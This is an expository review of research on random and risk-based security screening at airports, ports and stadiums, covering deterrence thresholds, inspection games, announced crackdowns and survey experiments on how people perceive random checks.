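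In the example with T = 25%, a group of five whose members the computer rates independently has a 92% chance of finding at least one who is not flagged. The group would succeed about 74% of the time, compared with 41% without test runs. If the computer always flags all five or none, the group does no better than the lone attacker's 32%.

Even when members are rated independently, test runs can lower the group's chance of success if the profile is already good. Martonosi gives a case with five members, weaker secondary screening (p₂ = 0.5) and T = 55%. If the computer flags 80% of terrorists, an attack without test runs succeeds 56% of the time. With test runs, the chance of both finding an unflagged member and succeeding is 53%, which is below T, so by her rule the group abandons the plot. If the computer flags only 30%, test runs raise the chance of success from 71% to 79%.

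Selection on 11 September was closer to independent than to perfectly linked, since the computer flagged some members of the plot and missed others. A group that size would have had ten people whom neither the computer nor the document check had picked. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite press reports that the ringleader, Mohamed Atta, and other hijackers had flown the same routes in the preceding weeks to see whether they raised suspicion. Martonosi and Barnett add that the hijackers knew from these trial runs that secondary screening did not threaten their plan. If it had, they might have tried to avoid selection, so even 32% may overstate how well the computer would do against people with a reason to avoid it.

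### Profiles against chance when nobody tests

Press reached a similar conclusion about profiling by calculation, without any test runs. He found that checking people in proportion to their risk does no better than checking them uniformly at random. Let g be the probability that a given person is the wrongdoer, and q the probability that any one check picks that person. If that person is the wrongdoer, staff need 1/q checks on average to reach him, so the overall average is the sum of g/q over the whole population. If staff set q equal to g, every term is 1 and the sum is N, the number of people. If they pick uniformly at random, q is 1/N and each term is N × g, so the sum is again N, because the probabilities g add up to 1.

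Checking only the riskiest people is even worse by this measure, because anyone outside that group has q = 0 and staff never find a wrongdoer among them.

Press's square-root rule needs fewer checks than any of these methods, but a University of Texas release, *Researcher proposes statistical method to enhance airport secondary security screenings* (2009), notes that it assumes accurate risk estimates. ASIS's *Traditional Profiling Ineffective, Study Says* (2009) adds that Press did not distinguish behavioural profiles from racial or ethnic ones.

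Press also considered checks that sometimes miss. It then takes more checks to find people who are harder to detect. If a check is a quarter as likely to work on one person as on another who is equally suspicious, staff should check the first person twice as often. He compares favoring people who are easier to detect to searching only under the lamppost.

Press counts the checks staff need to find the wrongdoer, a measure that suits a smuggler who keeps coming back. For an attacker who passes once, what matters is whether staff search him that day. If they can search only a few people, they should then search those with the highest estimated risk, provided the estimates are right and the attacker cannot respond to them. In the earlier population, ten of the 1,000 people account for half the total probability, so searching those ten would find the attacker half the time, while ten random searches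 would find him 1% of the time.

A profile can do much better than random selection against attackers who don't know how it works, but worse once they do. If it flags ten people in 1,000, a group that has made test runs will send one of the other 990, and staff who search only the ten will never find him. Combining the two methods, as US airports did, ensures that even an attacker with a clean record could be randomly selected.

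### Attackers who accept failure, and those who go elsewhere

Some attackers may not care about the odds. No screening rate deters someone with T = 0, so against that person, checking a random 30% of people is worth exactly 30% as much as checking everyone. Martonosi, drawing on the same RAND work, argues that even suicide attackers usually do care about the odds. Their leaders want successes that others will notice, and a person willing to die in a spectacular attack may be unwilling to go to prison for a failed one.

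She illustrates this with a rule that removes a suitcase from the aircraft if its owner does not board. Without the rule, someone could check in a bomb and leave the airport. If the explosives scanner found it, the police might never find him. Under the rule, he has to wait at the gate, where they can arrest him. This makes failure worse for the attacker, so K and T both rise and the same detection rate deters more people.

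A check that deters an attacker may only displace the attack to another target. Martonosi and Barnett acknowledge that deterring an attack on an aircraft "might only lead to mayhem elsewhere" but reply that this is true of every successful security measure. They count only attacks on the original target. Martonosi took this approach from US drug policy, where officials counted an operation as a deterrent if it forced smugglers onto a riskier or more expensive route.

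This is a reasonable definition for an airport, but it can greatly overstate the benefit to the public. Suppose that everyone who stays away in the first table above attacks an unguarded place instead, and succeeds 80% of the time. Checking everyone would then reduce successful attacks from 80% to 65%, rather than to 25%. The public would have been better off if those people had tried the checkpoint, where half of them would have failed. With a random 30%, successful attacks would fall to 72%, slightly worse than the 71% that detection alone would achieve if nobody were deterred.

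The availability of other targets also affects T. Martonosi and Barnett suggest that terrorists may have a high threshold for attacking aircraft because so many targets on the ground are easy to attack. If so, modest screening can keep them away from airports because they have somewhere else to go. The public loses less from this displacement if attacks on those other targets would kill fewer people or take more preparation. A policy can also close one route and leave a similar one open. After September 2001 the US government banned mail packages heavier than a pound from passenger planes, but the same planes continued to carry much larger cargo shipments, mostly unscreened. How often attackers switch targets or routes in practice has to be measured in field studies.

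### How many shipping containers to inspect

The consequences of failure are central to research on whether inspecting a fraction of shipping containers could deter someone from smuggling in a nuclear bomb. Bier and Haphuriwat (2011), in *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect*, treated this as a game in which the government announces how many containers it will inspect and how it will retaliate, and the smuggler then decides whether to try. Their model covers nuclear bombs, dirty bombs and assault rifles. It gives a method for finding the fraction to inspect but not the fraction itself, because it doesn't include numerical estimates of detection rates or retaliation costs.

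*Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis, 2011) used public data to make numerical estimates and concluded that the government would probably need to inspect every container unless it could inflict very heavy losses on the attacker in retaliation. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) restates the formula and the estimates behind it.

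The smuggler values a successful attack at v, which is set equal to the damage. The attempt costs him a, and retaliation costs him k₁ if he succeeds and k₀ if he is caught. If inspectors check a fraction f of containers and find a bomb in an inspected container with probability p, he expects to gain (1 − fp)(v − k₁) − fp × k₀ − a. He stays away when this is zero or less, which requires

f × p ≥ (v − k₁ − a)/(v − k₁ + k₀)

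The best estimates are $3 trillion for v, $2.98 trillion for k₁, either $0 or $50 billion for k₀, and between $500 million and $1 billion for a. The estimate of p ranges from 0.5 to 1. For a single bomb, these figures give the following fractions.

| Retaliation that the smuggler expects | Fraction to inspect if p = 1 | Fraction to inspect if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 100% | even 100% is too little |
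| Only after a successful attack | 95% to 98% | even 100% is too little |
| After a successful or a failed attempt | 27% to 28% | 54% to 56% |

The bottom row supports partial inspection only if inspectors are good at finding bombs. It corresponds to a smuggler with a threshold of about 73%, near the top of the range that Martonosi and Barnett assumed for terrorists. If inspectors find every bomb in the containers they check, inspecting a random 30% deters him as completely as inspecting every container. If they find only half, he has an 85% chance of getting a bomb through a 30% inspection, so he tries.

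The result is fragile, though, because it needs retaliation to wipe out more than 99% of the value of a successful attack. If retaliation cost the smuggler $2.9 trillion instead of $2.98 trillion, a reduction of less than 3%, the required fraction would rise from about 27% to 66% even with perfect detection. The required fraction also depends on the estimate of p and the number of bombs. If the smuggler sends two bombs in separate containers and needs only one to arrive, inspectors have to find both, and the required fraction rises to about half. With five bombs it is about three quarters.

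The threat of retaliation also has to be credible. Shan and Zhuang add a final stage in which the government decides whether to carry out its threat. It retaliates only if the damage to its reputation from backing down would be worse than the financial and political consequences of retaliating. A smuggler who expects the government to back down will ignore the threat. Shan and Zhuang find that when retaliation after a successful attack is not credible, deterring a single bomb requires inspecting every container. Terrorists without a territory may also be hard to punish, so they assume the threat can work indirectly, through the states that might supply a bomb or the leaders who order its use.

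The fractions in these models are far above what the US customs service aimed for in the 2000s. According to figures from 2004 and 2007 cited by Bakshi, Flynn and Gans (2014), it considered about 5% to 6% of containers risky enough for a closer look at the paperwork or a physical examination. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the models, where every container has the same chance of inspection, because customs chose containers by risk. At the $30 per container that Haphuriwat and colleagues assumed, inspecting all 12 million containers would cost $360 million, far less than the $3 trillion damage of an attack. But *Evaluating the Viability of 100 Per Cent Container Inspection at America's Ports* (2005) found that scanning everything is worth the cost only if an attack is quite likely or would do very great damage, and warned that the extra land and labour needed could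 make it impracticable.

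## Inspection games and announced crackdowns

In the container models the government announces its inspection rate before the smuggler decides. Inspection games can be used to work out how much the government gains by announcing first. An inspection game is played between an inspector who cannot check everyone and a person who gains by breaking a rule unless caught. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to studies of arms control in the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

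### The rate that removes the incentive

Suppose a stadium bans alcohol. A fan who smuggles in a bottle saves $10 on drinks unless staff find it, in which case they throw him out and he loses a ticket worth $90. If staff screen a fraction f of fans and a check finds a smuggled bottle with probability p, smuggling gains him an average of 10 × (1 − fp) − 90 × fp dollars. This is zero, the same as obeying the rule, when f × p is 10%. To remove the incentive, staff have to screen 10% of fans if checks find every bottle, or 20% if they find half.

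In general, breaking the rule does not pay when

f × p ≥ gain / (gain + penalty)

The gain is what the person gets if he succeeds and the penalty is what he loses if he fails, both compared with obeying. Only their ratio matters, so a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9 give the same 10%. The right-hand side equals 1 − T, where T is Martonosi's deterrence threshold. It is 75% for an attacker with a threshold of 25%, so staff whose checks find 90% of weapons would have to check 83% of people to deter him. A rate high enough to deter people from bringing bottles may therefore have no effect on bombers.

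Some people do not weigh the odds. Suppose that of every 1,000 fans, 200 would bring a bottle if they expected to gain from it, and ten would bring one whatever the risk, perhaps because they forgot the flask in their coat. The table assumes that checks find every bottle and that fans who expect neither to gain nor to lose by bringing one obey the ban.

| Fans checked at random | Bottles deterred | Bottles found | Bottles that get in | Share of full benefit |
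|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 210 | 0% |
| 9% | 0 | 19 | 191 | 9% |
| 10% | 200 | 1 | 9 | 96% |
| 30% | 200 | 3 | 7 | 97% |
| Everyone | 200 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

Above a 10% screening rate, extra checks deter no one else, because the 200 fans who weigh the odds have already given up. They only stop more of the other ten, in proportion to the screening rate. Going from 30% to everyone takes 700 more checks and keeps out seven more bottles. For this crowd, screening a random 30% therefore brings far more than 30% of the benefit of screening everyone. Screening 9%, however, brings only 9% of the benefit.

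### When the stadium decides day by day

Suppose each check costs the stadium $2 in staff time, and each bottle that gets in costs it $40 in cleaning and fights.

| | Fan obeys | Fan brings a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check him | Fan $0, stadium −$2 | Fan −$90, stadium −$2 |
| Staff do not check him | Fan $0, stadium $0 | Fan +$10, stadium −$40 |

If the two sides choose at the same time, no fixed pair of choices is stable. When fans obey, the stadium saves money by not checking. When it stops checking, fans bring bottles, and checking is worth the money again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to use mixed strategies, meaning that they choose at random with fixed probabilities. Staff check 10% of fans, so a fan does equally well on average with or without a bottle. And 5% of fans bring one, so a $2 check is worth 5% × $40 = $2 to the stadium. Among 1,000 fans, 50 bring bottles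 and 45 of the bottles get in.

In the formulas that *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives for such games, the inspection rate depends only on what the rule-breaker stands to gain and lose, and the violation rate depends only on the inspector's costs. If the stadium raises the penalty from $90 to $190, staff need to check only 5% of fans. They cut back to that rate, and the share of fans who bring bottles stays at 5%. The economist Roland Kirstein found the same in a game between an athlete and an anti-doping enforcer, where heavier punishment does not raise compliance and total deterrence is impossible.

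Fewer fans bring bottles if checks become cheaper or catch more bottles. If a check costs $1 instead of $2, the violation rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. If a check still costs $2 but catches only half the bottles, the rate rises to 10%, because each check is worth half as much to the stadium.

### Announcing the rate and hiding the draw

Commitment is the inspector's ability to fix and announce an inspection rate before the other side acts. If the stadium commits to checking slightly more than 10% of fans, and fans believe it, nobody who weighs the odds brings a bottle. Staff check almost the same share as before, but the violations disappear. The stadium's cost per fan falls from $2 to about 20 cents. Fans are no worse off, because without commitment they expected no gain from bringing a bottle.

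When an announced rate works, the checks start to look pointless. After a season in which staff find no bottles, a manager will want to save the money spent on checks, and if fans expect him to, they will start bringing bottles again. Von Stengel's inspector solves this by using a roulette wheel or another device whose odds the other side can verify. A stadium could select fans by machine and publish the number of checks after each match, so anyone could see that staff had checked about 5,000 people in a crowd of 50,000.

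A long relationship can sometimes replace a formal commitment. In Achim and Knoepfle's (2024) model, an inspector who cannot commit to an inspection policy but deals with the same party over time can still get that party to comply fully and report its own lapses. The model fits a regulator inspecting a factory better than a stadium screening thousands of strangers.

The stadium can publish the rate but should not reveal early which fans or lane it will check. Suppose it emails the chosen 10% the day before the match. Those fans leave their bottles at home, and the other 90% know they won't be checked. Of the 200 fans who would bring a bottle if it were worth the risk, 180 do so. Staff check 100 of every 1,000 fans and find none of these bottles. If fans know only the 10% rate, none of the 200 brings a bottle.

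Publishing the screening rate helps only if the rate is high enough to deter people. A stadium that can check only 5% of fans would do better if fans overestimated the rate. If the stadium announced the true rate, they would learn that bringing a bottle is worth the risk.

### Checks that people can count

The stadium has a new crowd at every match, but when an inspector visits the same site repeatedly, the other side can learn from each visit. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and an opponent who can count them. Von Stengel extended the game to several violations of different value. His example is the theft of nuclear material in small amounts, where the most valuable theft is the one that provides the last of the material needed for a bomb.

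Suppose an inspector makes one visit in a seven-day week, and a site manager gains 1 from a single violation but loses 9 if the inspector catches it. If the inspector picks the day at random, each day has a 14% chance of a visit, above the 10% that should deter the manager. But the manager can wait until the visit is over and break the rule safely later in the week. He can do this unless the visit falls on the last day, so he breaks the rule in 86% of weeks.

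In von Stengel's solution, the inspector visits on each of the first six days with probability 1/16 and on the last day with probability 10/16. A manager who breaks the rule on the first day expects to gain 15/16 − 9/16 = 6/16. If he waits until after the visit, he has a safe day left in six weeks out of 16, so he again expects 6/16. He cannot do better. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the manager obeys until the visit and then breaks the rule in the 37.5% of weeks when the visit comes before the last day.

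The inspector could do even better by dropping the quota and deciding each morning by a separate draw with a one-in-seven chance of a visit. He would make the same number of visits on average, but the risk of inspection would be 14% every day, whatever happened the day before, and breaking the rule would never be worthwhile. However, a third of weeks would pass without a visit, and others would have two or more. Von Stengel mentions a possible extension of his game in which the overall frequency is agreed and a public device makes the draws.

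A stadium that tells staff to make exactly 100 checks has the quota problem too. If they finish an hour before kick-off and someone outside notices, everyone who arrives after that is safe from being checked.

### Several flights and several machines

At an airport, the attacker can also choose which flight to attack and what weapon to carry, while the screener has several kinds of equipment to allocate. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) worked with the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to model this situation as a "threat screening game" in *One Size Does Not Fit All*. Earlier models of this kind were used to plan police patrols at Los Angeles airport. Unlike patrols, checkpoints also have to process large numbers of innocent people, who take up capacity on the same machines.

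In the game, each passenger belongs to a category that combines a TSA risk level with a flight. Each passenger goes through a screening team, which is one machine or a combination such as an X-ray and a walk-through metal detector. Each team has its own probability of finding each type of weapon, and each machine can handle only so many people an hour. The screener commits to a probability of sending each category to each team. The attacker cannot change his risk level, but he knows these probabilities and picks the hour, flight and weapon that suit him best. The screener therefore looks for the plan that makes the attacker's best option as bad for him as possible.

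An invented example with two flights shows how the balancing works. Each flight has 100 passengers, and a successful attack would cause 10 units of damage on flight A and 5 on flight B. A quick check finds 50% of weapons and a thorough one finds 90%, but staff can give the thorough check to only 100 of the 200 passengers. The table shows the average damage from an attempt on each flight.

| Passengers who get the thorough check | Expected damage, flight A | Expected damage, flight B | What the attacker chooses |
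|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on each flight | 3.0 | 1.5 | A |
| All 100 on flight A | 1.0 | 2.5 | B |
| 75 on flight A, 25 on flight B | 2.0 | 2.0 | Either |

Checking both flights equally leaves the more valuable one exposed, while doing every thorough check on that flight drives the attacker to the other. The best plan gives passengers on flight A a 75% chance of a thorough check and those on flight B a 25% chance, which cuts the worst expected damage by a third compared with equal checking. If the attacker can also choose between a gun and plastic explosive, staff have to balance the checks for each weapon too, because a team that finds nearly every gun may find few explosives.

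Brown and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method quickly solves every case with many flights and machines. One difficulty is that the ideal probabilities may call for an average of 2.8 passengers from some category to go through a machine, and when several teams share the machine, staff cannot always mix rosters of whole passengers to get that average. Their algorithm first solves the easier problem with fractions of passengers, then adjusts the capacity limits until whole passengers fit. In their tests it matched the theoretical best score and ran orders of magnitude faster than the standard method.

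In the same study, plans that set screening by both risk level and flight did better than plans that used only risk level or no categories. This was almost inevitable, because a planner who knows the flight can always ignore it. The games were randomly generated, with the loss from an undetected attack set between 1 and 10, so we can infer little about real airports from the size of the gain.

Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning*, criticised the early models for assuming that the screener knows how many passengers will arrive each hour and clears them all within it. Passengers come in bursts before flights, and long queues tempt staff to switch to faster, weaker checks. Their version chooses a team for each passenger on arrival, based on the current queues, but never lets the risk exceed a fixed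 limit, so an attacker gains nothing by arriving at the busiest time. In their experiments, this method kept risk at the level of the earlier models and cut the average delay by 25%.

### Concentrating checks on some people

In threat screening games, passengers are treated unequally because their flights or risk levels differ. Separate research finds that it can help to treat identical people unequally and to tell them so.

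Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 1 by breaking a rule and lose 9 if caught, and an inspector can make only 50 checks. If he spreads the checks randomly over everyone, each person faces a 5% risk and expects to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 by breaking the rule. All 1,000 break it, he catches 50, and 950 get away with it. If he instead picks 500 people arbitrarily, announces that he will check a random 10% of them, and leaves the others alone, those 500 have nothing to gain by breaking the rule, so they obey. The other 500 break it, and he catches nobody. The same 50 checks have cut successful violations from 950 to 500. A manager who counted only catches would wrongly conclude that the policy had failed.

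Concentrating checks helps only when the inspector has too few to deter everybody. With 80 checks, he could deter 800 people in this way, while giving everyone an equal 8% chance of being checked would still deter none. With 100 checks, he can deter everyone with an equal 10% chance, and concentrating the checks on half the people would only leave the other 500 undeterred.

The idea applies to higher rates too. If people give up only when the risk of being checked reaches 60%, a random 30% check deters nobody and catches 300 of 1,000. Checking 60% of an announced half takes the same number of checks and deters all 500 people in it. When people cannot leave the announced group, a partly predictable check can work better than a random one. This contradicts what the Rutgers team told the security directors.

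Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that incentives need to be concentrated on people who find the desired action hard. His main subject is school tests. A pupil who finds learning hard may study nothing if the test could cover anything, because each topic is unlikely to come up. If the teacher announces exactly what the test will cover, the pupil learns at least that material. Similarly, a thin police presence everywhere will not slow down drivers who badly want to speed, but an announced presence on one road might.

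Eeckhout, Persico and Todd worked out the general rule in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010). In their opening example, police can check 50 of 100 citizens, and half the citizens would commit a crime unless they were certain to be caught. If police choose whom to check at random, nobody is certain to be caught and 50 crimes occur. If they instead check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, and eye colour has nothing to do with crime, only 25 crimes occur. The crackdown works in this model because people know their risk exactly. Some criminologists instead explain crackdowns as a bluff that makes people overestimate the risk after the police have quietly left.

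Whether crackdowns help depends on how many people each increase in the rate of checks deters. If each extra point deters fewer people than the last, police should check everyone at the same rate. If increases over some range deter few people until the rate nears a threshold, police should split the population so that nobody is checked at a rate in that range. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that police never need more than two rates.

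The lower rate can be above zero. Suppose half of 1,000 people are deterred by a 5% risk of being checked, the other half only by a 40% risk, and the inspector can make 100 checks. Checking everyone at 10% deters the 500 cautious people but uses twice as many checks as needed. Announcing a 40% rate for 143 people and 5% for everyone else deters 571. Using all 100 checks on 250 people at 40%, and none on the rest, deters only 250. Eeckhout and colleagues criticise Lazear's scheme because it assumes no checks outside the announced area. For a checkpoint, their result supports a low random rate for everyone with an announced higher rate for some.

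### Belgian speed traps and the problem of switching

Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory on police radar controls in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to 2003. The police announced in newspapers, on the radio and online that they would monitor a section of motorway during a six-hour window. They did not say where the hidden machine would stand, which direction it would face or how long it would operate, so drivers faced random checks within an announced crackdown. On the two main motorways, the estimated chance of being monitored was 20% to 24% during an announced control and under 2% otherwise.

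The announcements reduced speeding slightly. Depending on the statistical model, the share of drivers who sped fell by between 5% and 15.5% on one main motorway, between 8% and 18.7% on the other, and between 1.9% and 8.6% on a shorter road. On the second motorway, the 8% estimate means that speeders fell from 5% of drivers to 4.6%. More than four fifths of speeders kept speeding, although their risk of being caught had risen at least fourteenfold. Some may have missed the announcement or thought the fine too small to matter.

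The police behaved much as the theory predicts. When their budget for tickets more than doubled, they announced more controls instead of making each one more intense. But the data cannot show that crackdowns work better than checking at an even rate, because the police never tried an even rate. Eeckhout and colleagues inferred the shape of drivers' response to enforcement by assuming that the police were already doing the best they could.

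The theory also requires that people cannot move between the groups. In the example with 50 checks, anyone in the announced half who can switch to the other half will do so and break the rule there. If a fifth of them can switch, successful violations rise from 500 to 600, still far fewer than the 950 under random checks. The crackdown loses its advantage only when nine in ten can switch, because random checks of 5% stop so few violations.

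Belgian drivers had little reason to switch routes, because leaving the motorway meant slow country roads and slowing down for a whole section added only about three minutes. An attacker who plans ahead, by contrast, can choose his flight after hearing which ones get extra checks, or send an accomplice from the unchecked group. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005), an earlier version of their work, lists screening to deter terrorism among the possible uses, but people have the strongest motive to switch in that setting.

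Audit theory, which deals with people who can adapt, favours random checks. The Cato Institute (2022), a US think tank, summarises it as showing that random audits beat predictable ones when monitoring is costly and people can hide what they do. This is compatible with the case for crackdowns, because the two theories make different assumptions about whether people can avoid the checks. A stadium might use an announced crackdown against bottles by assigning fans to groups by ticket after sales have closed. An announced crackdown against weapons would be dangerous, because a few people who managed to switch groups could do most of the damage.

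Even where nobody can switch, a crackdown treats similar people differently. The Belgian police rotated their controls across roads and times, and Eeckhout and colleagues think a plausible reason was to share the burden fairly.

### When nobody knows the attacker's payoffs

These models depend on what an attacker gains from success and loses by failure, which nobody knows. A stadium can guess what a bottle is worth to a fan, but the value of a bombing to a terrorist group is speculation. The exact rates in the examples therefore should not guide policy, though some of the conclusions need much less information.

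Under random selection, every attempt fails with probability f × p, whoever makes it and whatever their motive. If staff make the same number of checks but spread them unevenly, some group is checked at a rate below f, and an attacker who can join that group will do so. An inspector who knows nothing about the attacker and thinks every target is equally valuable therefore gets the best guaranteed result by selecting everyone with the same probability.

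The threat screening game extends this guarantee to targets of unequal value. In the example with two flights, the 75–25 plan keeps expected damage at 2 whichever flight the attacker picks, so the screener does not need to know which one he prefers. Brown and colleagues assume the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. If he wants something else, the screener's expected loss from an attempt is the same or smaller. The plan still depends on estimates of the damage and of how often each team finds each weapon, and errors in these estimates can leave a flight exposed.

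In von Stengel's model, all the inspector needs to know about the site manager is the ratio of the penalty to the gain. The inspector's schedule is the same whether the manager plans one violation or five, and he does not need to know whether any have already succeeded. This holds as long as the penalty grows in proportion to the manager's potential gain, and von Stengel proves that it fails otherwise.

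Even this ratio is uncertain, but at the stadium, checking too few fans can cost far more than checking too many. If the manager thinks the penalty is between four and 19 times the gain, the rate that deters lies between 5% and 20%. Checking 20% costs $400 per 1,000 fans, which is $200 more than necessary if the true threshold is 10%. At that threshold, if he checks only 9%, the 200 fans who weigh the odds all bring bottles, 182 get in, and the total cost is $7,460. When the penalty is large and each check costs little, it is better to check too many people than too few. This advice doesn't apply to an attacker whom no feasible rate would deter, because checks are then useful only for what they detect.

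Crackdowns are more sensitive than an even rate to wrong guesses about how much checking deters people. Suppose the inspector with 50 checks announces a 10% rate for half of the 1,000 people. If it takes 12% to deter them, he deters nobody and catches 50, the same as he would have at random. If 4% is enough, an even 5% rate would have deterred all 1,000, but under the crackdown the 500 people outside it break the rule.

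Real people also react less abruptly than the people in these examples. In a laboratory experiment by Cason and Gangadharan (2006), *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on their past compliance. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, and a simple model in which people make mistakes explained the difference. If fans behave the same way, a 9% rate would deter some of them and a 10% rate would not deter them all, so a stadium would gain something from each increase instead of everything at a single threshold.

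## Scenario experiments: how would-be smugglers and passengers judge random checks

In the models above, attackers know the odds at the checkpoint and act on them. Real attackers usually have to guess the odds, so how much a check deters them depends on what they believe the odds are. Researchers in Zurich studied these beliefs by asking ordinary people to imagine smuggling something past airport security.

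### A random 30% and a random 90%

Stotz, Bearth and colleagues (2020) ran two online experiments for *Evaluating the Perceived Efficacy of Randomized Security Measures at Airports*, in which participants imagined carrying an explosive dummy through a security check. Participants knew only what share of passengers staff screened, and they rated how likely they were to get through. Each participant saw one screening rate in the first experiment and several in the second. Participants thought that random checks of 90% and of 30% of passengers were both easier to beat than a check of everyone.

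They were right, but the size of the sample matters a lot. If a search finds 90% of dummies, a smuggler gets through 10% of the time when staff search everyone, 19% when they search a random 90% of people, and 73% when they search a random 30%. The researchers concluded that people distinguish between screening everyone and screening some, but ignore what fraction is screened.

If so, an airport that now screens everyone could lose a lot of deterrence by exempting even one passenger in ten. The same tendency would help a venue that wants to add a random check, because a 30% check would worry people about as much as a 90% one. The venue case is an extrapolation, since the experiments compared random checks with full screening, not with no screening.

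### When the chance of detection is the same

Scurich and John (2014), in *Perceptions of Randomized Security Schedules*, had earlier compared universal and random searches with equal detection rates. In one version, staff either search everyone and find a quarter of the contraband, or search a random quarter of people and find everything they carry, so they catch one smuggler in four either way. In other versions they catch one in ten or one in two. At every rate, participants generally had no preference about which venue to attend. They found the random search more convenient and the universal search safer and fairer, but saw no difference in deterrence.

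Scurich and John's participants answered as visitors, who may find it hard to judge what would deter a criminal. Stotz, Bearth and colleagues (2021), in *Keep the status quo*, put the same choice to 624 adults in German-speaking Switzerland, asking which of two airports they would rather fly from and which they would rather smuggle illegal objects through. Participants could also answer that they had no preference. About half read Scurich and John's wording, and the rest read a version stating explicitly that both airports were equally likely to detect illegal objects.

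Many participants did not understand this. When the researchers asked which airport was more likely to detect a smuggler, only 34% of those who read the original wording and 48% of those who read the explicit wording answered that the two were equally likely to do so. People who rated themselves as good with numbers did no better. The table shows the choices of all 624 participants and of the 252 who answered correctly.

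| | Airport that checks everyone | Airport that checks at random | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As passengers, all participants | 40% | 25% | 34% |
| As passengers, those who answered correctly | 20% | 23% | 57% |
| As smugglers, all participants | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| As smugglers, those who answered correctly | 12% | 45% | 43% |

Even among participants who knew that the detection rates were equal, almost four times as many would smuggle through the airport with random checks as through the one that checks everyone. Their estimates of success differed much less, at 5.1 out of 10 for the random airport and 4.7 for the other.

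Someone who accepts that the odds are equal has little reason to prefer either airport. Stotz and colleagues suggest that participants may have suspected that staff really pick people who look or act suspicious, and thought they could avoid being picked. Some may also have doubted that the thorough search would find everything. If it finds only 80% of what people carry, the random airport catches a fifth fewer smugglers and is the better choice for them. Participants who answered the question about detection correctly had read the figures, but they may not have believed them.

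Seeing two systems side by side may also create a preference. In *Attacker Deterrence and Perceived Risk in a Stackelberg Security Game* (Ridinger, John and colleagues, 2016), participants played attackers against a defender who guarded either one target picked at random or every target imperfectly. The expected payoff was the same under both schemes. Participants who faced only one scheme behaved the same way whichever it was. Participants offered both schemes preferred the one the paper calls "fixed". If this was the imperfect guard on every target, as the name suggests, their preference was the opposite of the Swiss smugglers'.

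### Smuggling through a fictional airport

In *Increasing the deterrence of airport security checks by managing expectations through communication* (2021), Bearth, Hofer and colleagues replaced the abstract descriptions with websites. They asked 510 people in Switzerland to imagine being in a financial emergency and having agreed, for a large sum of money, to carry a small parcel of illegal items to an airport's departure gate. Each participant then looked at one of four versions of a fictional airport's website and chose whether to fly on a weekday or at the weekend.

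All four versions described the regular security check. Two added that staff would check every third passenger at busy times. One of these two and one of the other two also included a notice that additional checks could happen anytime and anywhere at the airport. Participants rated their chance of getting through and how much the security measures deterred them, both on scales from 1 to 11.

| Website | Chance of success | Deterrence |
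|---|---|---|
| Regular check | 4.89 | 8.15 |
| Regular check, with notice | 4.78 | 7.78 |
| Random checks at busy times | 6.03 | 7.67 |
| Random checks at busy times, with notice | 5.97 | 8.09 |

Participants who read about random checks rated their chance of success at about 6.0, compared with 4.8 for the others, a statistically significant difference (p < .001). Both groups rated deterrence similarly. The notice seemed to increase deterrence at the airport with random checks and reduce it at the airport without them, but this interaction was borderline (p = .055) and explained only about 1% of the variation in answers. The notice did not affect the perceived chance of success.

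The scenario told participants that they had already accepted the job, and they could not refuse it. Their deterrence ratings therefore recorded how the security measures made them feel, not whether they would have turned the job down. This may explain why people who expected to succeed more often were no less deterred.

The bigger problem is that the random checks applied only at busy weekends, so participants who read about them knew when the airport would check fewer people. These participants were more likely to choose the weekend, and 99 people gave the random checks as their reason. Their choice was sensible, because two thirds of passengers would go unchecked, but it exploited a predictable gap. The experiment would have tested randomness better if the lower rate had applied every day. The weekend checks were also predictable to anyone who counted, because they picked every third passenger.

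The ratings also fell less than the odds did. If we read the scale as running from 0% to 100%, participants put their chance of being caught at about 62% under the regular check and 50% when the website described random checks, even though these covered only a third of weekend passengers. This reading is loose, because a rating is not a probability and some participants in the second group planned to travel on a weekday, but it fits the earlier finding that people pay little attention to the screening rate.

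The 30% claim is about adding a random check to a universal one, whereas the Zurich experiments mostly asked about replacing a universal check. The closest they come to testing the claim is comparing the regular check with and without the notice about additional checks. Stated deterrence was lower with the notice, though with roughly 130 people in each group the difference may be due to chance. Bearth and colleagues suggest that the notice may have made participants suspect that the regular check was careless. The notice also gave no screening rate, so participants could not tell whether the additional checks were common or rare.

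### What passengers think is fair

In *Keep the status quo*, participants in the role of passengers rated an airport that checks everyone as fairer, more secure and better at deterring crime than one that checks people at random. They rated the random airport better only on waiting time and staff costs, and they considered fairness more important than waiting time. Random checks give every passenger the same chance of a search, but participants may have judged fairness by the outcome, in which some people are searched and others aren't.

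Nguyen, Rosoff and John (2017), in *Valuing Equal Protection in Aviation Security Screening*, asked 222 American travellers what they would give up to avoid screening that treats passengers differently. The amount they would give up, which the paper calls the "equity premium", depended on how staff picked people. According to CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, travellers saw little difference between random selection and selection by behaviour, but viewed selection by personal profile much more negatively. Women were 2.8 times as likely as men to support waiting an extra 15 minutes for more equal treatment.

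Keeping a basic check for everyone may not remove these doubts. *Keep the status quo* describes studies by Nguyen and John in which every passenger went through a metal detector or scanner and some then had a closer check. Participants still thought the traditional system was more secure. But they had no information on detection rates, and may have assumed that the traditional system checked everyone thoroughly. If so, it is unsurprising that they preferred it to a system that checked only some passengers thoroughly.

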